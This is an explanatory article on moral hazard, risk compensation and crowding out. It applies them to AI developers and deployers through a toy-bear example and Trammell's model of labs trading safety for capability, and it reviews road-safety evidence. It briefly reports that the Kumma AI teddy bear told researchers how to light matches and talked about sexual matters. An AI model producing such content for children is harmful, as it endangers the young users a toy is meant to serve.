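# Moral hazard and risk compensation: how expected protection changes conduct, from insurance and alliances to AI safeguards

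## What are moral hazard and risk compensation?

Moral hazard is a change in conduct that occurs because someone else will bear part of the resulting loss. A shopkeeper with generous fire insurance, for example, may be slow to replace old wiring. Risk compensation is riskier conduct in response to a measure that makes an activity safer, as when a driver goes faster because the car has airbags. Both ideas apply to people, firms and states that expect protection, and both changes in behaviour can offset some of the protection's benefit.

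A company that makes a talking teddy bear faces a small version of the problem. It can rent access to another company's language model, add a voice and some instructions, and put the result inside the toy. It must then decide how much child-safety testing to do itself, knowing that the model's supplier has already done some. FoloToy, a company in Singapore, built a bear called Kumma on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma had told its researchers how to find and light matches and had talked at length about sexual matters. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). The toymaker in the examples below is an imaginary firm in the same position.

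The developer is the company that trains a model and supplies it to others, here OpenAI. The deployer, here the toymaker, builds the model into a product and offers it to users, and the user is whoever talks to the product, here a child. (OpenAI's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, calls the toymaker a "developer", as the software trade does with anyone who builds on a service.) A safeguard is a measure by the developer that prevents, blocks, detects or punishes misuse of its model, and misuse is harmful use by the deployer or its users. In terms that also fit insurers and allies, the developer is the protector and the deployer is the protected party, whose conduct may change. A guarantee is a promise, explicit or expected, to prevent a loss or to bear it.

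*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) puts these roles into an economic model. One provider invests in the safety of its language model, which benefits every firm that rents the model. Each firm can add safety training with data closer to its own task, which benefits that firm alone. The firms choose how much to add after the provider has invested, so they can rely on the provider's work. The basic version assumes that only the firms bear the losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or regulators' penalties, because the provider does not fully control how they deploy the model. Under this assumption, a child's injury affects a firm's decision only if it could lead to a penalty or harm the firm's reputation.

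### Four responses to protection

Suppose the developer promises to pay any parent who sues over what the bear said. Each claim now costs the toymaker less, so another week of testing saves it less money, and it may skip the week. This is moral hazard, in which a party takes less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Care means the effort or money the protected party spends to make a loss less likely or smaller. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for frontier AI, ties the size of the effect mainly to policy limits. An insured company may take less care as its insurer covers more of the loss.

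Now suppose the developer offers no money but improves its filter for sexual content. The toymaker still bears the losses if something goes wrong, but because the bear is safer, it may do more of what it wants, such as allowing longer conversations or putting a lower age on the box. This is risk compensation, which Hedlund's survey of the theory for a world conference on injury prevention describes as the idea that people "use up" the additional safety. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* adds that a driver who goes faster because of a belt and an airbag also endangers pedestrians and cyclists, who have neither. It compares people to thermostats that hold risk at a set level. This is a strong version of the theory, since it implies that hardly any safety measure would make people safer for long.

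The offset is the share of a protection's expected benefit that is lost because people change their behaviour. If a filter should cut harmful conversations from 100 a month to 40, but the toymaker takes more risks in response and the number rises to 55, the offset is 15 out of 60, or 25 per cent. If the offset is above 100 per cent, the protection does more harm than good. A toymaker can also take more risk without becoming less careful. If it sells twice as many bears, each as well tested as before, it has raised its activity level, meaning how much of the risky thing it does, and harmful conversations still double.

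In everyday speech, people confuse moral hazard with risk compensation. Solman, answering a reader's question on the PBS website, calls speeding because of a seat belt moral hazard, but a driver who crashes still suffers the broken ribs. The usual remedy for moral hazard is to make the protected person bear part of the loss, but here the driver already bears most of it.

Crowding out happens when one party reduces its own protective effort because another party provides such effort. The toymaker had planned ten days of tests, but does only two after learning that the developer already tests for sexual content. Nobody has taken over the toymaker's losses, and it has not made the bear's design bolder. The cut may even be sensible, since a test that repeats the developer's will find little. It does damage when the toymaker's own tests would have caught something the developer's could not, such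 as how the bear's cheerful character affects the model's answers after an hour of talk.

Free riding, living off the effort of others, does not require a protector. Suppose ten toymakers rent the same AI model, and one of them could run tests for $30,000 that would be worth $10,000 to each of the ten. The tests would be worth $100,000 in total, but nobody runs them because whoever did would lose $20,000. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) sets out the general case, which the economist Bengt Holmström analysed in 1982. Members of a team produce an output *Y* together, and member *i* receives a share *α* of it. The member weighs the cost of a little more effort *e* against *α* · ∂*Y*/∂*e*, although the team gains ∂*Y*/∂*e*. When effort is hidden and the team must pay out exactly what it earns, there is generally no way to share the output that produces the efficient amount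 of effort. Monitoring or penalties can help, as can an owner who keeps whatever is left over. Economists also call this moral hazard, in a wider sense that covers any hidden and costly effort.

Careless conduct alone is not evidence of any of the four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have weaker reasons to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A toymaker might test very little even if the developer supplied no safeguards, because the child bears the harm. Any claim of moral hazard therefore compares the care people take with the protection to the care they would take without it. Selection can bias this comparison. If careless firms seek out the best-protected models, the firms using those models will look as if protection had made them careless. Economists call this adverse selection,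 which concerns who enters an arrangement rather than how they behave inside it.

### From fire insurance to incentives

Fire insurers used "hazard" for anything that started fires or made them more likely, such as lightning or a wooden frame, and in the mid-nineteenth century they began to speak of moral hazards too. Baker (1996), in *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, found the earliest use of the phrase in an American underwriting guide first published in 1862. In an 1867 guide, the insurer Aetna told its agents to consider the moral hazard first, and to ask whether the applicant was peaceable or quarrelsome, an old resident or a stranger, solvent or in financial difficulty. It also warned against any contract under which the owner would profit from a fire, since that could tempt decent people. The phrase thus covered both bad character and temptation. Insurers charged more for a wooden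 building, but they told agents to turn away a suspect owner.

Baker doubts that insurers practised what they preached. Agents earned commission on premiums regardless of claims, and around 1900 overinsurance was so common that about half the American state legislatures had passed laws requiring insurers to pay a policy's full face value after a total loss. Not everyone had always thought it wrong to take more risks when insured. In a 1601 statute, the English Parliament praised marine insurance because it encouraged merchants, especially young ones, to venture more freely. Some extra risk-taking by AI deployers may be worth having too.

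Kenneth Arrow brought the phrase "moral hazard" into economics in 1963, in an article on medical care that defined it as "the effect of insurance on incentives". Patients may have little control over falling ill, but they choose their doctors and may choose ones who prescribe expensive treatment more freely. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that extra use of medical care was a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", as reprinted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. Everyone who buys the insurance shares the cost of one patient's extra visits, so that patient has no reason to hold back. Pauly concluded that the best policy may leave some medical costs uninsured.

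Arrow conceded that point but disputed the rest. He answered that an economy works well when trust between the parties is strong enough that people do not cheat even when they would gain from it. According to Baker, later economists mostly followed Pauly and left character out of the theory. Arrow's objection still matters for deployers, because a toymaker whose engineers take pride in a safe toy may keep testing after the financial incentive has shrunk.

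Holmström's 1979 article *Moral Hazard and Observability* argued that the problem can arise wherever people share risk and their private actions change the odds, not only in insurance. A product warranty makes the manufacturer the consumer's insurer, so the consumer may take less care. Baker points out that limiting the manufacturer's liability makes the consumer the manufacturer's insurer, so the manufacturer may take less care too, which advocates of "less protection" tend to miss. By the same logic, an AI developer whose contracts leave all accident costs with deployers is also protected. *The morals of moral hazard* reports critics' complaint that people use the concept's scientific appearance to justify cuts in insurance and public goods.

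### Before and after the loss

Economists call it ex ante moral hazard when an insured person takes less care to prevent a loss. They call it ex post moral hazard when, after a loss, the person spends more on recovery or does less to keep the cost down because the insurer is paying. The toymaker that tests less before launch is an example of ex ante moral hazard. A toymaker that keeps the bear on sale after complaints begin, while it waits for the developer to correct the model, is an example of ex post moral hazard.

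The evidence is stronger for ex post moral hazard than for ex ante. Baker reviewed the studies available in 1996 and concluded that insurance affects what people do to recover from a loss more than what they do to prevent it. Health insurance, for example, may lead people to see the doctor more often without making them any sicker. Most of the worry about deployers concerns ex ante moral hazard, so the well-known findings on health insurance support that worry less than their fame suggests.

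### When protection can change conduct

People respond to the protection they expect, whether or not they have it. Havard (2023), in *Ever since the invention of insurance over 300 years ago*, defines moral hazard by the risks people become more inclined to take because they "have reason to believe" an insurer will pay. A toymaker cannot relax because of a safeguard it has never heard of, but if it wrongly believes the AI developer screens every answer for children, it will test less without being any better protected.

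The protected party must also control the conduct in question, and its care must affect the outcome. The toymaker writes the bear's instructions, picks the age group and sets the launch date, but it has no say in how the developer trained the model. Baker observes that even drivers only partly control accidents, since other people design the cars and the roads. Care must also take time, effort or money, because otherwise nobody gains by dropping it. A toymaker that spends a few more weeks testing in October may miss the Christmas season.

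Finally, some of the conduct must be hidden from the protector. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) note that the traditional results on market efficiency can still hold when insured people influence their own chances of loss, as long as others can observe their precautions. The insurer can then require those precautions in the contract and refuse to pay people who don't take them. A developer can read the conversations that pass through its servers if it chooses to, but it does not see whether the toymaker ran any tests before launch. In Kumma's case, the suspension came after outside researchers had published their findings.

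Baker lists another assumption, that money makes up for the loss. This is often untrue for people. Money can't restore an eye, for example, which is a good reason to doubt that insured people are careless with their eyesight. But a manufacturer facing a lawsuit loses the money it spends defending and settling the claim, and insurance can replace that. Most deployers that matter here are companies, so losses that money can't make up for do less to limit moral hazard among them than among patients or drivers.

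### Paying, preventing and restraining

Protection can cover a loss, prevent it, or restrain the protected party, and the likely response differs for each. A developer covers a deployer's loss when it pays the deployer's legal bills. It also does so, less visibly, when the public blames it instead of the toymaker for what a toy bear said. The likely response to this kind of protection is moral hazard, which should grow with the share of the loss that the developer takes on.

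A filter that blocks sexual content prevents some losses without changing who bears the rest. The toymaker may respond with risk compensation or crowding out, but it won't necessarily take less care. Its tests lose value if the filter catches the same failures they would have caught. But testing may become more worthwhile if the filter handles the crude failures and leaves a short list of subtle ones that the toymaker can fix.

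Restraint encourages more care. OpenAI's rules forbid any use that endangers or sexualises minors, and the company says it monitors and enforces them. A toymaker that expects enforcement has more to lose from a bear that breaks the rules than one that rents an unsupervised model, because a suspension can cut off the model its product runs on. Insurers restrain customers in a similar way when they inspect a factory, price each customer's risk separately or refuse cover to firms that ignore a safety standard. But restraint may also lead the toymaker to hide what it does or move to a model with looser rules.

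A single safeguard can have several effects at once. When a developer's monitoring system catches a sexual answer from a toy, it may block the answer, count it towards suspending the toymaker, and give the toymaker someone to blame when a parent complains. If the toymaker tests its toys as much as before, the safeguard may have had no effect on its testing, or the fear of suspension may have cancelled out the reassurance of the filter.

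## When does protection make a rational party less careful?

A party that weighs costs against benefits adds precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves. Protection changes the party's conduct by raising or lowering that saving. A model with one party and one decision can show both effects. The toymaker figures below are illustrative, not measured.

Count money in thousands of dollars. If the toymaker takes no care, it is certain to have an accident that costs it 100 in lawsuits and lost sales. It can buy care *x* at a cost of *x*, and the probability of the accident is then e^(−*x*). The first unit of care brings that probability down from 100 per cent to 37, the second brings it to 14, and every further unit removes the same 63 per cent of whatever risk remains. The toymaker minimises its expected cost:

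*x* + 100·e^(−*x*)

A little more care costs 1 per unit and reduces expected accident losses by 100·e^(−*x*) per unit, so the toymaker stops adding care where 100·e^(−*x*) = 1. That gives *x* = ln 100, or about 4.6, and an accident rate of 1 per cent. The toymaker spends 4.6 on care and expects to lose 1 to accidents, for a total of 5.6.

### The developer pays

Suppose the developer promises to pay a share *s* of the loss. The toymaker now minimises *x* + (1 − *s*)·100·e^(−*x*), so its best level of care is *x* = ln(100(1 − *s*)). When the developer pays half, care drops to 3.9 and the accident rate doubles to 2 per cent. When the developer pays 90 per cent, care drops to 2.3 and the rate reaches 10 per cent. At 99 per cent, the toymaker buys no care and the accident is certain.

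Up to that point the toymaker's own expected loss stays at 1, because it cuts care as cover rises, but the developer's bill grows. A developer that budgeted for 90 per cent cover using the 1 per cent accident rate of unprotected toymakers would set aside 0.9 and pay 9 on average. The total cost of care and losses, whoever pays, is 5.6 without cover, 5.9 with half cover and 12.3 with 90 per cent cover. The first 50 percentage points of cover therefore waste 0.3, and the next 40 waste 6.4.

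Insurers limit carelessness by leaving part of the loss with the insured, since no motor policy can specify how closely a driver must watch the road. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) explains that the best way to divide the loss depends on what care affects. If care affects only whether an accident happens, a deductible works best, with the insured paying up to a fixed amount and the insurer paying the rest. If care affects only how bad the accident is, the best contract covers small losses in full and large ones in part.

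Parra and Winter also discuss limited liability, which protects a party even if nobody has promised to cover its losses. A toymaker with capital of 10 cannot lose more than 10, whatever a court awards. It chooses a care level of ln 10 = 2.3, exactly as if someone had covered 90 per cent of its loss. If the developer guarantees everything above the first 10, the toymaker's care does not change, though the injured child's family is much more likely to get its money. The effect of a guarantee on care therefore depends on how much the party stood to lose without it.

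### The developer blocks accidents

Now suppose the developer pays nothing but runs a filter that stops a share *s* of the accidents the toymaker's care lets through. The accident rate becomes (1 − *s*)·e^(−*x*), and the toymaker minimises *x* + (1 − *s*)·100·e^(−*x*). This is the same expression as before, so the filter reduces the toymaker's care by as much as a promise to pay the same share of its losses.

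For everyone else, the two are very different. With a 90 per cent filter, the toymaker lets through ten times as many failures as before, the filter stops nine in ten of them, and the accident rate is still 1 per cent. The offset stays at 100 per cent until the filter stops 99 per cent of failures, when the toymaker takes no care at all. Improving the filter further does lower the accident rate, and a filter that stops 99.9 per cent of failures reduces it to 0.1 per cent.

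This is crowding out, but it wastes nothing here. The toymaker's care and losses together fall from 5.6 to 3.3 with the 90 per cent filter, because the filter replaces precautions that cost more. But the toymaker keeps the whole gain, and children who use the bear are as likely to come to harm as before. A developer that built the filter to protect them has achieved nothing for them. Whether the fall in care matters therefore depends on who the safeguard was meant to help, as well as on how far care falls.

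### Both have to work

Some safeguards protect only if the deployer does its part. Suppose the developer offers a stricter filter for children, which switches on only when the toymaker's software correctly reports that the user is a child. Harm is avoided if the filter works, with probability *s*, and the software reports the age correctly, with probability 1 − e^(−*x*). The toymaker now minimises *x* + 100·(1 − *s*(1 − e^(−*x*))), and its best level of care is *x* = ln(100*s*), which rises with *s*. If the filter works half the time, the effort of getting the age right is often wasted, and care is 3.9. If it works 90 per cent of the time, care is 4.5. The extra care brings the harm rate to 11 per cent, against 11.8 if care had stayed at 3.9. The gain is small, but it comes from better protection making the toymaker more careful, which is the opposite of moral hazard.

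| Share *s* | Care if the developer pays or blocks | Accident rate if it pays | Accident rate if it blocks | Care if both must work | Accident rate if both must work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 2% | 1% | 3.9 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 10% | 1% | 4.5 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100% | 1% | 4.6 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 4.6 | 1.1% |

### What hangs on the exponential formula

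Whether care rises or falls does not depend on the formula, as long as the accident probability *p*(*x*) falls with care at a diminishing rate. Payment and blocking both reduce what another unit of care saves, so care falls. A filter that needs the toymaker's cooperation increases that saving, so care rises. Payment also raises the accident rate for any such *p*(*x*), because it reduces care without preventing any accidents itself.

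The offset under blocking is exactly 100 per cent because each unit of exponential care removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Testing probably doesn't work like that, since the tenth day tends to find a smaller share of the remaining faults than the first. With *p* = 1/(1 + *x*), where each unit of care also removes a smaller share than the last, the unprotected toymaker takes 9 units of care and has a 10 per cent accident rate. A 90 per cent filter would cut the rate to 1 per cent if care stayed the same. Instead, care falls to 2.2 units and the rate falls only to 3.2 per cent, an offset of 24 per cent.

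If early care instead does little and later care does a lot, as when a test team needs weeks to learn the product, *p* = e^(−*x*²/2) may fit better. Under that formula, the same 90 per cent filter raises the accident rate from 0.29 to 0.39 per cent. Once the filter stops about 97.8 per cent of accidents, care drops from 1.6 to zero and the accident rate jumps from 0.6 to 2.2 per cent. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) showed that, even in the simplest model of an insurance market, effort can jump or reverse direction as the terms of a policy change.

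The model supports the claim that a better filter will probably reduce overlapping tests. But because nobody has measured which curve describes a deployer's testing, the model can't predict how large the reduction will be or whether users will end up safer.

### When insurance and care go together

The toymaker above got its protection free, but an insured party pays a premium, and if the premium falls when the party takes more care, it has a financial reason to be careful. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes it less likely. In a warehouse, sprinklers are mostly self-insurance and sound wiring is self-protection. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, reports their finding that insurance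 and self-insurance are substitutes, while insurance and self-protection, "surprisingly", can be complements, meaning that people who buy more of one may also want more of the other.

Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives the standard form of the underlying problem. A party with wealth *w* that may lose *ℓ* chooses effort *e* to maximise

*p*(*e*)·*u*(*w* − *e* − *ℓ*) + (1 − *p*(*e*))·*u*(*w* − *e*)

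where *u* is the value it puts on its final wealth. Insurance then does two things, which Healthcare Economist sets out with the equations. It narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one, so avoiding the bad one is worth less. But if the price of cover depends on the probability of loss, effort also makes the cover cheaper. A fair price per dollar of net payout is *p*/(1 − *p*), which falls as effort reduces *p*.

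In the toymaker's case the two effects cancel exactly. If an insurer observes the toymaker's tests, covers a share *s* of losses and charges what it expects to pay, the premium is *s*·100·e^(−*x*). The toymaker's expected total cost is then (1 − *s*)·100·e^(−*x*) in uncovered losses, plus the premium, plus *x* for care, which adds up to *x* + 100·e^(−*x*). This total is lowest at about 4.6 units of care, whatever share the insurer covers. If the insurer cannot see the tests and charges everyone the same, the premium no longer depends on *x*, and care falls as it did when the developer paid.

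Whether protection makes a rational party less careful therefore depends on whether the insurer monitors and rewards care. Ehrlich and Yin, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, call that "a rather unlikely prospect" for typical health insurance, where premiums reflect the community as a whole. A developer that charges careful and careless toymakers the same price also gives no discount for care.

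Insurance can reduce care even when the insurer monitors it perfectly. A more cautious toymaker, one that would pay 62 to escape a coin toss over losing 100, buys 5.1 units of care when uninsured and has an accident rate of 0.6 per cent. With full insurance priced on its actual care, it buys 4.6 units and the rate rises to 1 per cent. This isn't moral hazard, since the toymaker pays for the extra accidents through its premium. It had been overspending on care because it had no other way to reduce its risk. With mild caution like this, insurance raises care only where accidents remain more likely than not even at the best level of care, which is true of few products that anyone would sell. Money spent on care is gone even if the accident happens, which makes a cautious party's worst outcome worse. When accidents are very likely, insurance eases that worry and makes care more attractive.

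### Care and activity level

A party can also respond to protection by doing more of the risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated an injurer's choice of care, *x*, from its choice of activity level, *y*. Society wants to maximise *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y*·*l*(*x*), where *a* is the injurer's benefit from the activity after the cost of care and *l* is the expected accident loss per unit of activity. An injurer that must pay for every accident (strict liability) maximises the same expression, so it chooses the socially best care and activity level. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care falls below a standard, so it meets the standard and then owes nothing for any accidents. Shavell's drivers are careful on the road but go out "on a mere whim", driving until another mile brings them no benefit, because pedestrians bear the accident losses from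 the extra miles.

Protection can also increase accidents by making a risky activity more worthwhile. Suppose the toymaker sells bears in batches, must spend on care for each batch, and values the last batch at 10 − *y* when it makes *y* of them. It makes batches until that value equals the cost of a batch. Without protection, a batch costs 5.6 in care and expected losses, so the toymaker makes 4.4 batches. A 90 per cent filter lowers the cost to 3.3, so it makes 6.7. The accident rate per batch is still 1 per cent, because the toymaker's reduced care exactly cancels the filter's benefit. But the extra batches lead to about 50 per cent more accidents, so the total offset is over 100 per cent. If the developer pays 90 per cent of the losses instead of providing the filter, the toymaker also makes 6.7 batches, but the accident rate is 10 per cent and there are 15 times as many accidents as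 without protection.

Making protection conditional on care can restore the right level of care but still increase accidents, because it makes the activity cheaper. Suppose the developer pays all the losses of any toymaker that buys the full 4.6 units of care. Each batch then costs the toymaker 4.6 instead of 5.6, so it makes 5.4 batches and accidents rise by 23 per cent. For negligence, Shavell proposed that courts demand more than the efficient level of care, partly because a stricter standard makes the activity less attractive. A tax on the activity would also work, but someone has to choose the level of the standard or the tax.

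Much of a toymaker's testing is a one-time cost spread over every bear it sells. If it tests once for the whole line, doubling sales doubles the cost of an undetected fault, so it tests more thoroughly. In the exponential model, it adds 0.7 units of care for each doubling, which is just enough to keep the total number of accidents constant. Growth is more dangerous when each use needs its own care, such as a person reading flagged conversations.

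Shavell also looked at sellers whose customers bear the losses. If customers know how risky each seller is, they avoid the dangerous ones, and sellers take proper care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, sellers take too little care. A restaurant, for example, gains nothing from being cleaner than the rest if diners won't notice or pay more, so every kitchen stays too dirty. Parents choosing between talking bears probably know only the average risk. A toymaker in such a market may have been taking little care before the developer protected it, so the safeguard would have less care to displace.

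Shavell proved that when victims can also take precautions, no liability rule based on care and harm leads both sides to choose the right level of activity. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible under a rule that divides the loss between them. The later models with a developer and a deployer have a similar problem.

### Trammell's model: safety as a lower price for risk

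So far the toymaker has chosen care and quantity, but it could also build a bolder product. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) models this choice and leaves out care, so that only risk compensation remains. The protected party is an AI developer, or "lab", and its protectors are outsiders who do safety work.

The outsiders first supply an amount *S* of safety work. The lab then picks *C*, an index of how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes a catastrophe or does not, and the probability of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*). More capability makes survival less likely, and more safety work makes it likelier at any given *C*. The lab's utility is 0 in a catastrophe and *C* + *k* otherwise, so *k* measures how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The lab maximises

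(*C* + *k*)·e^(−*C*/*S*)

The derivative with respect to *C* is e^(−*C*/*S*)·(1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*), which is zero when *C* = *S* − *k*. The survival probability is then e^(−1 + *k*/*S*). If *S* is no larger than *k*, the lab sets *C* to zero and survival is certain.

If *k* = 0, the probability of survival is e^(−1), or 0.37, however much safety work (*S*) is done. The lab raises capability by one unit for each unit of safety work, so the offset is 100 per cent. If *k* is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, more safety work lowers the probability of survival. With *k* = 1, it falls from 0.61 at *S* = 2 to 0.47 at *S* = 4. More safety work raises the probability of survival only if the lab considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe (*k* below zero).

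Trammell explains this as a change in price. A lab must give up some capability to improve its chance of survival. Doubling *S* lets it have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, which halves the price of capability, much as better carrot farming makes carrots cheaper relative to potatoes. Whether a shopper then buys fewer potatoes depends on how readily she accepts carrots instead. When *k* is positive, a lab that forgoes capability still has something to enjoy if it survives. This makes it more willing to trade survival for capability, so it accepts a lower chance of survival when *S* rises. With *k* = 1, the lab's expected utility rises from 1.2 to 1.9 as *S* goes from 2 to 4, while everyone's chance of survival falls.

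The result also holds for some survival functions that are not exponential. If survival is 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* = 0, the lab chooses *C* = √(*S*/3) and survival is two thirds at every *S*. The result depends on safety work multiplying the capability available at each level of risk by the same factor. Work that makes a modest system much safer but a powerful one hardly safer would not do this.

The order of moves matters more, because safety work that arrives after the lab has settled on *C* raises survival with no offset. In practice people take time to respond, so even a measure that is eventually fully offset brings some safety before then, and anyone who looks for the offset too soon will miss it.

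### A ceiling on ambition

Trammell's strongest assumption is that more capability is always worth more, without limit. This doesn't hold for airlines, because flying as fast and carelessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little on the fare. So once planes were safe enough to be worth flying, further safety work made each flight much safer. Before then, safety work probably raised the number of crashes, because it led people to fly who would otherwise have found it too dangerous.

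To model this, suppose the lab gains nothing from raising *C* above 3. With *k* = 1, it reaches this cap at *S* = 4, and further safety work no longer leads it to build a bolder system. Survival is then e^(−3/*S*), which rises with *S*.

| Safety work *S* | Survival, no ceiling | Survival, ceiling at *C* = 3 | Survival, no ceiling, lab believes *S* is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
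| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

(The table uses *k* = 1 throughout; the figures for *S* above 4 and the ceiling of 3 are worked out here from Trammell's formulas.)

So the size of the offset depends on how far fear of an accident is holding the party back. Trammell compares heroin with alcohol. Far fewer people use heroin, and it currently causes fewer deaths, but if chemists made it as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people. In May 2024 Trammell judged that safety concerns were not yet restraining AI labs much, and expected both the restraint and the offset to grow as systems became more dangerous. A commenter on the post doubted that labs would ever hold back meaningfully, in which case safety work would be good without any offset. Trammell takes no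 position on whether the effect is large for AI, and the model cannot settle the question because nobody has measured how far a lab is from its ceiling.

The same test applies to deployers. A toymaker that already sells to every family it can reach, with every feature parents will pay for, has little room to respond to a better filter. But a toymaker that has kept its AI bear away from three-year-olds because it does not trust the model could respond by selling to them.

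### Believing in more protection than there is

Mistaken beliefs do not always make an offset worse. If Trammell's lab always thinks that twice as much safety work has been done as really has, it sets *C* = 2*S* − *k*, and survival is much lower at every *S*, but the effect of adding safety work has the same sign as before. The lab's response does change if it misjudges how much each addition contributes. A lab that overrates each addition, for example by believing that a doubling of safety work is a quadrupling, compensates more than a well-informed lab, and one that underrates each addition compensates less.

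Overconfidence in the filter can be worse for the toymaker than having no filter. Suppose the toymaker believes the filter stops 90 per cent of accidents, so it buys 2.3 units of care, but the filter stops only half. The accident rate is then 5 per cent, five times what it would be if the toymaker knew it had no filter. If it buys the same care and there is no filter, the rate is 10 per cent. The toymaker pays for most of these accidents, so its mistake hurts it too, but it finds out only after they happen.

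A party can also underestimate its protection. A toymaker that has never heard of a 90 per cent filter keeps buying 4.6 units of care, so it gets the filter's full benefit and its accident rate falls to 0.1 per cent. Trammell notes that safety work can rarely be kept secret from a lab, which has to know about an improvement to build it in. But a filter that runs on the developer's own servers works whether or not the toymaker knows about it.

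## Do people take more risks when an activity is made safer?

Most researchers who have looked for risk compensation on the roads have found either a small effect or none they could distinguish from chance. Few have found an effect large enough to cancel a safety measure's benefit. The clearest cases involve people who race or drive for a living.

To measure an offset, researchers need a figure for the protection's expected benefit. Leonard Evans, in a 1991 book chapter posted by Science Serving Society, gives the example of a guardrail that engineers expect to cut a driver's risk of dying on impact by 10 per cent. Researchers have to estimate the expected benefit because they can't observe it on real roads, where drivers may already have responded to the protection. Most disputes among researchers are about that estimate.

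### Peltzman and the American car safety rules

In the mid-1960s the US government began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died on the roads without these rules. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes how he related the death rate before regulation to income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers, the cost of an accident and a time trend, then projected that relation forward. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection. His 1975 article, quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

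Since engineers expected the rules to save many lives, this is an offset of about 100 per cent. According to Econlib, Peltzman also found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. Accidents that damaged only property became more common too. He explained these results by "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and inattention. Drivers give up some safety to drive more intensely, and they give up less in a car that protects its occupants. He thought the response could be trivial or substantial, and did not claim that theory determines its size.

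Peltzman's conclusion depends on his projection of the death rate without the safety rules. If the death rate had been about to stop falling for some other reason, a forecast based on the old trend would be too low, and rules that saved thousands of lives would seem to have saved none. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), Joksch built a trend model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such models mislead. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions and data as well as his model.

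Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended Peltzman's series to 1981 and added variables for car weight and the shares of driving done on rural roads and by trucks. They found extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars.

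In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), Robertson compared vehicles built under different standards rather than relying on a forecast. He used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, adjusted for vehicle type and age, and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths over that period. The regulated vehicles also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, which is the opposite of Peltzman's shift. More careful people may buy safer vehicles, but that would have to account for a very large difference.

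In a 2016 interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to do it again. He still stands by the theory, and says his critics dispute only how large the response is.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws are easier to study because American states passed them at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. A researcher can compare a state that has just passed a law with states that haven't, instead of projecting a trend.

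Some early studies of seat-belt laws found more deaths among people outside cars. Vrolix reports that Harvey and Durbin (1986), who studied the British law of 1983, found 23 per cent fewer casualties among car drivers but 7.8 per cent more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent more among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin cautioned that other causes might explain the increases. William Evans and John Graham (1991) found about 8 per cent fewer deaths among car occupants in data from the 50 American states. In states with weaker enforcement, deaths rose by 8.7 per cent among pedestrians and 14.3 per cent among cyclists.

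These increases add relatively few deaths, because far fewer people die outside cars than inside them. In the United States at that time, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 others died each year. An 8 per cent fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives. Even if deaths among the others rose by 14.3 per cent, the largest of Evans and Graham's figures, about 700 more people would die, a quarter of the number saved.

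Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, argued that many of the earlier results came from confusing cause and effect. People buckle up more where driving is dangerous, so places with many deaths can also have high belt use. Using belt-use rates for every state from 1983 to 1997, they first compared states with one another and found, as some earlier authors had, that more belt use went with more deaths both inside and outside cars. When they compared each state only with itself over time, more belt use went with fewer occupant deaths. Finally, they counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused, reasoning that politics, not the number of deaths, decided when a state passed its law. By this estimate, belt use reduced occupant deaths even more and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people.

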